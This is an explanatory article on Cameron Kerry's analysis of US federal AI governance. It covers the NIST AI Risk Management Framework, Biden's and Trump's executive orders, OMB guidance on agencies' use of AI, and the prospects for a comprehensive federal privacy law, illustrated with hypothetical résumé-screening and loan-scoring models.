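# Cameron Kerry on US federal AI policy: the NIST framework, executive orders and privacy law

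## Who is Cameron Kerry, and what tools does the federal government have for governing AI?

Cameron F. Kerry is an American lawyer who writes about privacy and artificial intelligence at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Under President Obama, he served as general counsel and then acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce. He has since written about federal efforts to set rules for AI, which include a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), executive orders, instructions to federal agencies, and privacy bills that Congress never passed. Kerry has argued that a comprehensive privacy law, which would cover personal data across the whole economy, would give Congress a starting point for regulating AI.

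### From Commerce to Brookings

Kerry once helped run the Commerce Department, whose work he now assesses. The department houses NIST, the government's agency for measurement science and standards. In Brookings' *NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023), he reminded readers that he was a former leader at Commerce and called NIST "a shining example of what government can do at its best". The article covers the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. He also conceded there that an earlier NIST guide, on privacy, had much less impact than the one on cybersecurity. Still, his predictions that a NIST document will catch on warrant some skepticism.

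Kerry has a more personal stake in privacy, because he helped write the proposal he has defended ever since. He came to Commerce from the law firm Mintz Levin in 2009, the year the department set up an Internet Policy Task Force. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Cameron F. Kerry*, his official profile from the period, lists him as co-chair of both the task force and a White House subcommittee on commercial data privacy. The two groups collected public comments in 2010 and published a first proposal that December. By March 2011, Kerry was urging Congress to pass a privacy law with "clear rules of the road" (Kerry, 2011, *Protecting Consumers & Promoting Innovation Online*). The White House released the finished plan in February 2012. Officials called it the privacy blueprint, a name easily confused with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five non-binding principles that a later White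 House published in October 2022.

The 2012 plan set out a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles: individual control, transparency, respect for context, security, access and accuracy, focused collection, and accountability. Respect for context was the most original, and Kerry illustrated it for a Senate committee in his *Testimony of Cameron F. Kerry* (2012). A social network may use what its members post to suggest new connections, because members expect that. If it uses the same posts for employment screening or credit decisions, it must give them prominent notice and a real choice. Kerry wanted Congress to turn the principles into law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to enforce them. Companies that followed an approved code of conduct, drafted with consumer groups, would get some legal protection.

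Kerry led the drafting of a bill along these lines but left government before the White House published one on February 27, 2015. Rampton (2015), in *White House releases draft bill to protect consumer data privacy*, reported that the technology industry thought the 24-page draft would hurt innovation, while privacy groups thought it was too weak. Kerry (2018), in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today*, called the effort "unfinished business". In *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round of federal privacy legislation*, published in April 2026, Kerry (2026) described the codes of conduct in a new Republican bill as a matter of "particular personal interest".

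According to Brookings' *Cameron F. Kerry*, Kerry joined the think tank in December 2013, is a visiting scholar at the MIT Media Lab, and campaigned in 29 states for his brother John Kerry, the 2004 Democratic presidential nominee. He was also senior counsel at the law firm Sidley Austin, where he worked on privacy, security and trade. Lawfare's contributor page, *Cameron Kerry*, lists the Sidley and Brookings posts side by side, so for part of his time at Brookings he also practiced law privately on the same subjects.

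Kerry leads two projects at Brookings. The Privacy Debate publishes work on national privacy legislation, including much of his own. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings founded in 2019 with the Centre for European Policy Studies, brings together outside experts and officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By Brookings' count, the forum held its 29th dialogue in March 2026. Kerry runs it with Andrea Renda of the European centre and Elham Tabassi, who was NIST's chief AI adviser, according to Lawfare's *Elham Tabassi*. Given his career and these colleagues, he is unlikely to have a low opinion of standards bodies.

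### Four tools and one résumé screener

Suppose a retail chain buys a program that scores 5,000 résumés and passes the top 200 to a recruiter. If the program was trained on the chain's past hires, it may reproduce the prejudices of whoever did the hiring, and the other 4,800 applicants will probably never find out why they heard nothing. What Washington could make the chain do about this depends on which tool it uses.

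| Tool | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Nobody, unless a law, regulator or contract adopts it | Nobody | NIST revises or withdraws it; any user can drop it |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, and others only where the president already has legal power over them | The president, through the agencies | A later president revokes it, or Congress or a court cancels its effect |
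| OMB guidance | Federal agencies, when they buy or use AI | The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the agencies' own officials | OMB replaces it |
| Statute | Anyone whom Congress names, within its constitutional powers | Whomever the statute names: a federal agency, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |

The AI RMF recommends that organisations test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. A chain following this advice might compare how often the program rejects men and women with similar experience. There is no penalty for ignoring the AI RMF or the Blueprint. Governments can, however, make a voluntary guide compulsory. Kerry points to NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework, which the federal government and 20 states now require their own agencies to follow.

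An executive order can have the force of law, but only when it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that the power to issue orders does not include the power to carry out policies "that are not otherwise authorized by law". So a president who thought résumé-screening software was unfair could tell the Labor Department to write advice about it, but could not order every retailer in the country to audit its software unless a statute authorized the order.

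Federal contractors are easier to reach. President George H. W. Bush ordered them to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, lasted less than fifteen months.

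OMB guidance doesn't apply to the retail chain, but it would apply to a federal agency that used the same program to hire clerks. OMB's March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, presumed that AI was "rights-impacting" if it controlled or significantly influenced pre-employment screening, according to Mondaq's *The Impact of New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance*. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put safeguards in place. After that, according to JD Supra, they had to stop using AI that lacked them unless they could show that stopping would increase risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede their work.

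This memorandum remained in effect after President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, because revoking an order does not by itself cancel what agencies have done under it. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which uses the term "high-impact" AI. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, and pre-employment screening is still on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

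How much this demands of the agency depends on how its recruiters use the scores. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, wants AI used in hiring. Its chief information officer complained, in a post quoted by Government Executive (2026), that filling a federal job takes 87 days on average. In an August 2026 memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM reasons that AI output is generally not the principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the material and reaches a conclusion that stands on its own. ExecutiveGov gives résumé screening as an example, provided that the deciding official reads the underlying record and does not rely solely on the AI summary. By that logic, an agency has a good case that its program falls outside the high-impact rules if its staff read all 5,000 files, but not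 if they read only the top 200, because the program's score alone then decided the outcome for everyone else.

Enforcement is weak. OMB has statutory authority to set binding policy for agencies' information technology, but no outside regulator checks that agencies comply, and a rejected applicant cannot count on the memorandum to win a lawsuit. OMB (2024) recorded that some public commenters on its draft had asked for additional consequences for agencies that failed to comply. The guidance was also not meant to govern the private market. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum on buying AI, expressly excludes agencies' regulation of AI that others use. Federal policy still has some influence on private companies. A vendor that has tested its screener for a federal customer may sell the tested version to the retail chain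 too, and the employment law firm Ogletree advises federal contractors to mirror the practices of the agency they work for.

Only a statute could bind the retail chain directly, whether or not it has a federal contract. Congress could require the chain to test the program, tell applicants that software scored them, offer a human review, and pay damages if it did none of this. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already forbids discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a program sorts the applicants, but it does not require the employer to publish how the program works. A new statute would also apply only to what its definitions cover. For example, a privacy law that exempted the data employers hold on job applicants would not apply to this program, even if its rules on algorithms were strict.

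A statute is hard to pass or repeal because both chambers of Congress must agree, and the president must sign the bill or Congress must override a veto. Congress can also use a statute to displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Disagreement over preemption is a major reason the country has no general privacy law.

### Why privacy law goes sector by sector

American privacy law is "sectoral," meaning that whether a federal statute protects a piece of information depends on the type of information and who holds it. Separate laws cover health records, financial data, children's data online, telecommunications and credit reports. A comprehensive law protects personal data in general, whoever holds it, with exceptions. The European Union's comprehensive law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has been in effect since 2018.

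Kerry illustrates the difference with his watch. The federal health privacy law applies when the watch sends his heart rate to his doctor, but not when it sends the same heart rate to a fitness app. Résumés raise a similar problem. The credit-reporting act can apply if an employer buys a background report on an applicant, but the address, work history and unexplained gap on the applicant's own résumé fit none of the usual categories.

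Congress passed data laws one at a time, as problems alarmed people, and Kerry describes the result as a "checkerboard". It passed the first ones in response to banks' and government agencies' use of mainframe computers. (Kerry dates both the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Privacy Act to 1974, but the credit act passed in 1970.) When the commercial internet arrived in the 1990s, policymakers chose to let it grow without general regulation. Companies would publish privacy policies, consumers would read them and decide, and the FTC would go after companies that broke their promises. Kerry told the Senate in 2012 that reading the policies of every site an average user visited would take 250 hours a year. By then, the sectoral laws largely did not cover search engines, social networks and advertisers, which handled much of what people did online.

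Without a comprehensive federal privacy law, states passed their own, as federal law mostly allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) counted at least 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws by August 2025. Most give residents rights to see, correct and delete their data and to stop companies selling it. These laws have made a federal law more attractive to businesses, which would accept one largely because it could preempt state laws and leave them with one set of rules. They have also made a federal law harder to pass, because states with strong protections do not want to lose those protections. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan bill that a House committee approved 53–2 in July 2022, never reached the House floor because California's leaders objected that it would weaken their state's protections. In 2018, Kerry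 expected that a strong enough federal baseline could resolve this conflict. By 2026, he thought agreement had become harder to reach because each new state law gives another state's delegation something to defend.

### Main events since October 2022

- **October 2022:** The White House publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- **January 3, 2023:** The 117th Congress ends, and the ADPPA lapses with it.
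- **January 26, 2023:** NIST issues version 1.0 of the AI RMF.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **March 28, 2024:** OMB issues M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI.
- **May 23, 2024:** A House subcommittee approves the American Privacy Rights Act, successor to the ADPPA.
- **June 27, 2024:** The full committee's scheduled session on that bill passes without a vote.
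- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- **January 23, 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which, as Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) notes, tells OMB to revise M-24-10.
- **April 3, 2025:** OMB issues M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
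- **December 11, 2025:** President Trump signs an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **March 2026:** The Trump administration publishes an AI framework that, in the summary of the law firm FKKS, calls on Congress to create a federal standard.
- **April 22, 2026:** House Republicans unveil the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that would override state laws, as Seddiq (2026), in *Congress Could Override State Data Privacy Laws*, reports.
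- **August 2026:** OPM issues its memorandum on AI in federal hiring.

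## Why did Kerry expect a voluntary NIST framework to matter?

Kerry expected the AI RMF to matter mainly because many companies and governments had adopted an earlier voluntary NIST guide, the 2014 Cybersecurity Framework. In a February 2023 Brookings article, published about three weeks after NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF, he argued that it could spread in the same way. His argument is reasonable, but his evidence is about how many organisations used the earlier guide and does not show that it made anyone safer.

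### What NIST wrote

Congress called for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST then held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts. The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is 42 pages long and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The right-hand column below applies them to a model that scores loan applications.

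| Characteristic | What it would mean for a loan-scoring model |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Its scores predict who will repay, and go on doing so as customers and the economy change |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment (rarely a worry with loans) |
| Secure and resilient | Outsiders cannot tamper with it or extract data from it, and the bank can cope if it fails |
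| Accountable and transparent | Applicants can find out that a model scored them, and someone at the bank answers for the result |
| Explainable and interpretable | Staff can describe how it works and why a given applicant scored badly |
| Privacy-enhanced | It uses and reveals as little personal data as it can |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It does not mark people down for their race or sex, whether directly or through a stand-in such as ZIP code |

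NIST treats the first of these as the base for the rest, since a model that predicts badly is useless even if it is private and secure. These qualities can conflict. For example, a short formula is easy to explain to a rejected loan applicant, but a more complicated model may predict repayment better. NIST warns that measurement can show how large such a tradeoff is, but not how to resolve it.

The working part of the AI RMF has four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants to train a loan-scoring model using ten years of records on past borrowers.

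Govern covers the bank's internal rules and continues throughout. The bank works out which laws apply (such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending), makes senior executives responsible for decisions about the risks, adds the model to an inventory of its AI systems, and plans how to retire it safely.

To map the risks, staff write down what the model is for, whom it could harm, and how severe and likely that harm is. They might notice that nearly all the past borrowers had salaried jobs, while the bank now hopes to lend to freelancers. They might then restrict the model to salaried applicants or abandon it, because NIST expects mapping to inform an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The bank also records its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept to achieve its goals.

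Next the bank measures the model by testing it with help from people who did not build it. If the model approves 60 percent of men and 48 percent of women with similar incomes and debts, the test will show the gap. It cannot easily show whether the rejected women would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them. NIST lists this sort of problem among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. The correct answers needed to check a model may not exist or be available. NIST wants organisations to document whatever they cannot measure.

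Finally, the bank manages the risks it found. It could retrain the model, have loan officers review the rejections, or go back to a simple scorecard. It could also launch the model as it is and record the remaining risk, because NIST allows an organization to accept a risk as well as mitigate, transfer or avoid it. After launch, the bank monitors the model, keeps a way to switch it off, and gives applicants a way to appeal.

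That option to accept a risk matters a lot to Kerry's argument. NIST advises stopping when severe harm is occurring or imminent, but it lets users set their own risk tolerance and choose which parts of the AI RMF to apply. If two banks found the same 12-point gap, one could fix it, the other could accept it, and both could truthfully say that they use the AI RMF. The second bank might lose a discrimination suit, but under the lending law rather than the AI RMF.

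NIST offers more detailed advice in an online playbook of suggested actions, which is also voluntary. Kerry compared the AI RMF's functions to "clues to a treasure hunt" and hoped the playbook would in time become a more definite map. He also noted that the AI RMF had fewer links to international standards than NIST's earlier frameworks, because AI standards were still immature. NIST can add detail through profiles, which adapt the AI RMF to one sector or technology. NIST's Jesse Dunietz gave a "financial lending profile" as an example in workshop slides. NIST planned to review the whole framework, with formal outside input, by 2028.

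### The Blueprint as a list of aims

The Blueprint takes the perspective of the person a system affects. Its five principles are safe and effective systems; protection from algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback. They mean that if the bank rejects a woman's application, she should know that a model scored her, get an explanation, and be able to reach a person who can reconsider the decision.

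Kerry argued that the AI RMF "provides a vehicle to implement principles" of the Blueprint within organisations. The government had intended the framework to serve a similar purpose from the start. At a NIST workshop on the draft in March 2022, an official from the White House science office complained that people had been talking about AI principles for years and called the AI RMF one of the "levers" for putting them into practice. She also compared the human fallback to pressing zero on the phone to reach an operator. NIST later published a crosswalk, a table matching parts of its framework to parts of the Blueprint.

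Kerry's claim accurately describes what a willing organisation could do. The bank can check for discrimination, protect data, explain its scores and hear appeals within the four functions. But the applicant cannot insist on any of it, so "bill of rights" is an odd name. Kerry also pointed to pressure from regulators. He noted that many of the organisations in question belonged to industries whose use of AI federal agencies were already examining, and he listed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau among the agencies working on guidance and possible enforcement. That pressure has since weakened in lending. Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025), wrote that the administration had dismantled the bureau, which regulates the dominant credit-scoring company.

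### The argument of February 2023

Kerry began by describing how he had changed his mind. Before 2014, he, Congress and the executive branch all thought it was too early for a broad federal law on cybersecurity. NIST then published the Cybersecurity Framework. By his account, a large majority of American companies applied it, as did the Bank of England, Siemens and Saudi Aramco. He also cited federal and state mandates for government agencies to use it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's use of it as a benchmark for the companies it regulates. The framework was translated into 15 languages, and Uruguay based its national framework on it.

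All these figures concern cybersecurity. Kerry had no adoption figures for the AI RMF, which was less than a month old.

Kerry argued that once enough organisations had adopted similar security practices, Congress had a consensus to write into law. He cited the ADPPA, which would have required certain basic cybersecurity measures. On this view, a voluntary guide can help lead to a binding rule by showing lawmakers what organisations can do.

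Kerry then addressed a counterexample, NIST's 2020 Privacy Framework, which had much the same design but was less successful. He attributed its weaker results to timing. European and Californian privacy laws had already taken effect, so many American companies had built compliance programs around those laws and had little use for another guide.

Kerry thought AI in early 2023 was more like cybersecurity in 2014. The European Union and Canada were still drafting their AI laws, while Singapore, the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were working on voluntary tools that resembled NIST's. He wrote that the AI RMF therefore had an "early mover advantage" and "could achieve similar uptake". Andrew Burt, founder of the AI law firm BNH.ai, also thought the AI RMF had a very good chance of defining the standard legal approach to AI risk, according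 to AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023).

### "A feature, not a drawback"

One objection is that companies can ignore a voluntary guide, and those that do may need it most. NIST partly concedes this, saying that risk management needs the right incentives inside an organisation and that using the AI RMF alone will not provide them.

Kerry replied that the framework's non-binding status "could be considered a feature, not a drawback". Lawmakers must define what they regulate, and if they define it badly, they restrict harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. NIST could address organisations of every size and in every sector because nobody faced a penalty for falling within the framework's scope. It could also revise the framework more easily than a legislature could revise a law.

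Kerry contrasted the framework with the EU's AI bill. The European Commission began with broad ambitions but narrowed its proposal to "high-risk" systems, which it estimated at only 5 to 15 percent of the total. The bill's reach then depended on where the boundary of that category lay. Negotiators got stuck on how to define AI and on what to do with general-purpose systems, whose risk depends on how people use them. The AI RMF avoids the boundary problem by leaving each organisation to decide how much to do, which is also the basis of the objection to it.

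Kerry admitted that this flexibility "does not ensure adoption" and that NIST would have to rely on "soft power". His stronger argument is the precedent in cybersecurity, where the voluntary guide came first and helped produce the agreement needed for a law. He has also proposed citing the AI RMF in a privacy statute, which would give it some legal force. So he was not offering the AI RMF as a permanent substitute for legislation.

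### Does the cybersecurity analogy hold?

One of the analogy's several weaknesses is that much of the Cybersecurity Framework's spread, which Kerry cites as evidence, was not voluntary. Many government agencies had to use it, and a company has a strong reason to follow a guide that its regulator treats as a benchmark. Soft power worked partly because governments that could impose requirements backed the framework. The AI RMF would need similar backing, which NIST cannot supply itself.

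Companies also have less incentive to follow a voluntary guide to AI than one to cybersecurity, because managers usually spend more to prevent losses they can see in their own accounts. A company that neglects cybersecurity may lose its own money, secrets and the use of its computers, although its customers suffer too. A bank whose model wrongly rejects good borrowers loses a little interest income and may never notice, while the applicants bear most of the harm.

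Adoption also doesn't show that the framework reduced harm. Kerry measured the Cybersecurity Framework's adoption by counting companies, states and translations, but he gave no figures on whether organisations that used it suffered fewer or smaller breaches. A reduction in harm is even harder to measure for AI. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game or oversimplify the existing measures. It left evaluations of the AI RMF's effectiveness to future work.

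The link to legislation is also weaker than it looks. The ADPPA was the only bill Kerry cited as a product of the cybersecurity consensus, and it had lapsed the month before he wrote. Agreement on security practices may have helped lawmakers draft the bill's security provisions, but it could not settle the dispute over preemption that stopped the bill.

Kerry's point about timing has held up better. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, about eighteen months after the AI RMF, and Canada's bill died in January 2025. NIST therefore did get a head start, though a short one in Europe. The Privacy Framework's failure doesn't prove that legislation always crowds out voluntary guides. The European privacy law set its own detailed duties, but a legislature can instead borrow NIST's work, which increases demand for the guide.

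### Uptake since 2023

Some American lawmakers have done this. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *United States* that numerous executive orders, bills and laws build on or incorporate the AI RMF. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers companies a defense if they discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act originally offered a similar defense, but legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect. The federal task force on state AI laws could also challenge such provisions, which give companies a reason to use the framework.

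There is little evidence that companies use the AI RMF, far less than Kerry could cite for cybersecurity. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on the framework, told Congress in 2023 that public and private bodies in the United States and abroad were adopting it, but she gave no figures (*Balancing Knowledge and Governance*). About 1,000 people had joined a NIST working group on generative AI by then, which shows interest, but joining commits a company to very little.

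Bank supervisors have their own guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which oversees national banks, has given its examiners a sixteen-part framework for judging how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. It applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents, while ordinary models fall under separate guidance on model risk. The bank in the example would probably consult its supervisor's guidance before NIST's.

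NIST has kept adding to the AI RMF. In July 2024 it published the generative AI profile, which stemmed from the Biden order. In April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes another project, in which NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, partly to help organisations adopt the AI RMF. The project could supply some of the concrete detail that Kerry found lacking in 2023.

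The agency can also still attract many participants, with more than 400 people taking part in its May 2026 workshop on handling AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Kerry had credited NIST's frameworks to this kind of open consultation, but the White House has not always consulted as openly. In August 2026 it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models, but it had not released the framework to the public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, which makes it hard for companies without a copy to adopt it.

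### The order to revise it

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the AI RMF. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), an online copy of the framework's opening pages, now carries a notice about this instruction and says a revised version is in progress. NIST's main page for the framework still offers version 1.0 for download. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated in September 2026 with the administration's new term for AI, still lists the AI RMF under its old title.

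The deletions might change less than the instruction suggests. Version 1.0 does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". One of the six parts of the govern function calls for DEI in the workforce that manages AI risk, and NIST separately recommends assessing the environmental impact of training and running models. Testing for fairness and bias comes under the measure function. If NIST cut only the DEI passages, the bank would still have guidance to test for its 12-point gap, though the team doing the testing might be less diverse.

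Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings wrote in July 2025 that NIST's work on reducing bias would be eliminated, and she doubted that anyone could free AI of ideology when the data behind it reflect a society's history. Her prediction has not come true for the AI RMF's published text, but the revision is unfinished. Kerry wrote about the export of American AI in the same collection and did not mention the framework. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the deletions.

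Kerry counted ease of revision among the AI RMF's advantages over binding law, because the framework could be updated as technology changed and understanding improved. The administration could use the same flexibility for political reasons, and it did not need a vote in Congress to order changes to the framework.

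## What did Kerry expect of Biden's executive order, and what outlasted it?

Kerry expected the Biden order to put almost every federal agency to work on AI, and for nearly fifteen months it did. The agencies had finished most of their assignments by the time President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The rules on the government's own use of AI survived in revised form. Developers of the largest models no longer had to report to the government, which had been the order's main requirement for private companies.

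### What Biden ordered

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) is mostly a list of assignments with due dates. NIST got 270 days to write a generative AI companion to the AI RMF, and the Treasury got 150 days to report on how financial institutions could manage AI's cybersecurity risks. Most called only for guidance or reports, but Biden went further on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate the AI RMF into its safety guidelines, and agencies were then to take steps to make some or all of those guidelines mandatory. Biden could only encourage independent regulators, such as the FTC, to act.

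Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure goods and services for national security. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose it on developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Developers had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

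Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the main threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Developers didn't need permission to train or release a model, whatever their tests found.

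Biden gave OMB 150 days to write guidance for the government's own AI, and OMB issued M-24-10 on the last day. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and adopt minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The safeguards Biden suggested, including checks for discrimination and human review of adverse decisions, came from the Blueprint and the AI RMF. National security systems were exempt, pending a separate memorandum.

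The privacy section required less. OMB had to evaluate how agencies buy "commercially available information", which includes personal data from brokers. Biden set no deadline for this evaluation, though he set many elsewhere in the order, and he excluded purchases for national security. NIST had a year to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way to publish facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one member.

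### "Full mobilization"

Kerry welcomed the order in the week Biden signed it. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, he called it "full mobilization of the federal government around AI" and the most thorough order in his experience. He expected it to affect federal contractors, research grantees, hospitals, schools and the developers of large models.

Kerry worried most that the work would strain agencies that had not yet mastered AI. He named the order's "talent surge" as an early test and said it was due within 40 days. The order actually allowed 45 days, and by then officials only had to set priorities and begin recruiting, so an agency could meet the deadline without having anyone who understood the software it was buying.

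Kerry thought two of the privacy measures could have a real impact. One was the work on privacy-enhancing technologies, such as differential privacy. The other was the review of data that agencies buy, which he called "long overdue". Brokers can sell an agency location records that it might otherwise need a warrant to get, so the review could have led to important limits. But Biden had ordered only an evaluation that might inform later guidance. The order also set no deadline for the review and made an exception for national security, neither of which Kerry mentioned. He did notice that the White House fact sheet asked Congress for "comprehensive privacy legislation", a phrase Biden had not used in his State of the Union address.

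He was also pleased that Biden had put Commerce in charge of promoting AI standards abroad. Kerry's Forum for Cooperation on AI had repeatedly found that shared standards could bridge differences between countries' laws. If American and European regulators accepted the same test for bias in a loan-scoring model, for example, its developer could test it once and sell it in both places. The order could not make foreign regulators accept any standard, and it gave Commerce 270 days to send the president a plan for engagement.

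### What his colleagues disputed

Kerry said little about the reporting rule, which other Brookings scholars argued over in the same collection. Mark MacCarthy thought it was nearly the only new obligation on AI companies and called the rest "pretty slim pickings". For example, Commerce would develop standards for watermarking AI output, but only government agencies would have to follow them. MacCarthy agreed with Biden's decision not to create a single AI regulator and wanted Congress to give existing agencies more power.

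John Villasenor argued that the reporting rule went too far, and that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act well beyond its purpose to build a new regulatory regime. He also warned that a government record of who held the most powerful models, and where the big computing clusters were, would give foreign spies a list of targets. Some Republicans in Congress also objected to this use of the act, according to ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI*.

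MacCarthy and Villasenor could both be right. Without a new statute, Biden's only options were voluntary measures and a strained reading of an old statute, and he used both. MacCarthy's complaint is therefore largely about Congress, which had not passed a new statute.

Courtney Radsch was more concerned about the power of the largest technology companies, and wrote in 2023 that Biden had given the FTC too small a part. In Brookings (2024), a second collection for the order's first anniversary, she reported that agencies had completed all 150 of their requirements by the administration's count, but that the order had done little to weaken the few dominant companies. Nicol Turner Lee had applauded the order's attention to discrimination but asked who would decide that an opaque system had violated someone's civil rights. By the anniversary she was urging Congress to write the order's safeguards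 into law to protect them from partisanship, and she noted that Trump planned to revoke the order, which he did less than three months later.

### The anniversary

Kerry was more positive in his comment on the order's anniversary, writing, "The agencies have handed in their homework." He judged the OMB guidance perhaps the most consequential result, and expected it to "flow into the marketplace" because federal agencies buy AI.

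This is plausible, but Kerry gave no example of a vendor that had extended OMB's safeguards to its private customers. Vendors also had little time to do so, because OMB replaced the guidance four months after agencies' deadline to comply. Radsch also hoped to use the government's buying power but feared that buying more AI would make Washington more dependent on the same few companies.

It was also unclear whether agencies would apply the guidance honestly. Sorelle Friedler, another contributor, thought it could protect people if agencies complied, but she pointed to poor compliance with a 2020 Trump order that already required them to publish lists of their AI uses. The Justice Department's 2023 list had four entries and no facial recognition, although government auditors had found that the department used it extensively. The Treasury, however, did more than Biden had asked. Aaron Klein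 praised it for following its assigned report with a public inquiry into how financial companies use AI.

Kerry also argued that OMB's categories of risky AI resembled the "high-risk" ones in the EU's AI Act, and that the American version was taking effect first. The categories are similar, but OMB's rules bound federal agencies, while the EU's also cover private companies, so the similarity doesn't give American job applicants the legal protection Europeans have. The EU has since put off its high-risk obligations by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for a Forum meeting in July.

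He saw the same resemblance in the national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 and the framework that came with it. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people for exercising protected rights, to suppress free speech or to draw certain inferences from biometric data. It also gave agencies 180 days to set up risk assessments for high-impact uses, a deadline that fell three months into the next presidency. But MacCarthy called the memorandum a missed opportunity because it barely touched on weapons that can kill without human control.

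Kerry closed by endorsing a remark by Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere. She had called the order "the mother of all AI legislation", but its main weakness was that it wasn't legislation.

### Did the order resemble Trump's own?

After Trump revoked Biden's order, Kerry told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "a lot of the broad strokes" of the order resembled Trump's first-term orders. As an example, he cited agency plans to use AI that was trustworthy, safe, and protective of privacy and individual rights. He also said he didn't imagine the new administration would want advanced models to reach China or other hostile actors.

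The comparison holds for some parts of the order and fails for others.

| Part of the Biden order | Precedent in Trump's first term | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for agencies' own AI | Strong: the 2020 order set principles for trustworthy use and required public lists of uses | OMB revised the guidance in April 2025 and kept most of it |
| Work on technical standards | Strong: a 2019 order told NIST to plan federal work on AI standards | NIST finished its generative AI profile in 2024, and it still stands |
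| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers training large models | Partial: an order of January 19, 2021 dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump froze pending rules |
| Checks for discrimination | Weak: general language about rights | OMB dropped the specific duty in 2025 |
| Reports by developers of the largest models | None | Lapsed with the order |

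Kerry was right about the government's own use of AI, the example he gave. But his comparison omits the reporting rule, which departed most from Trump's earlier policy.

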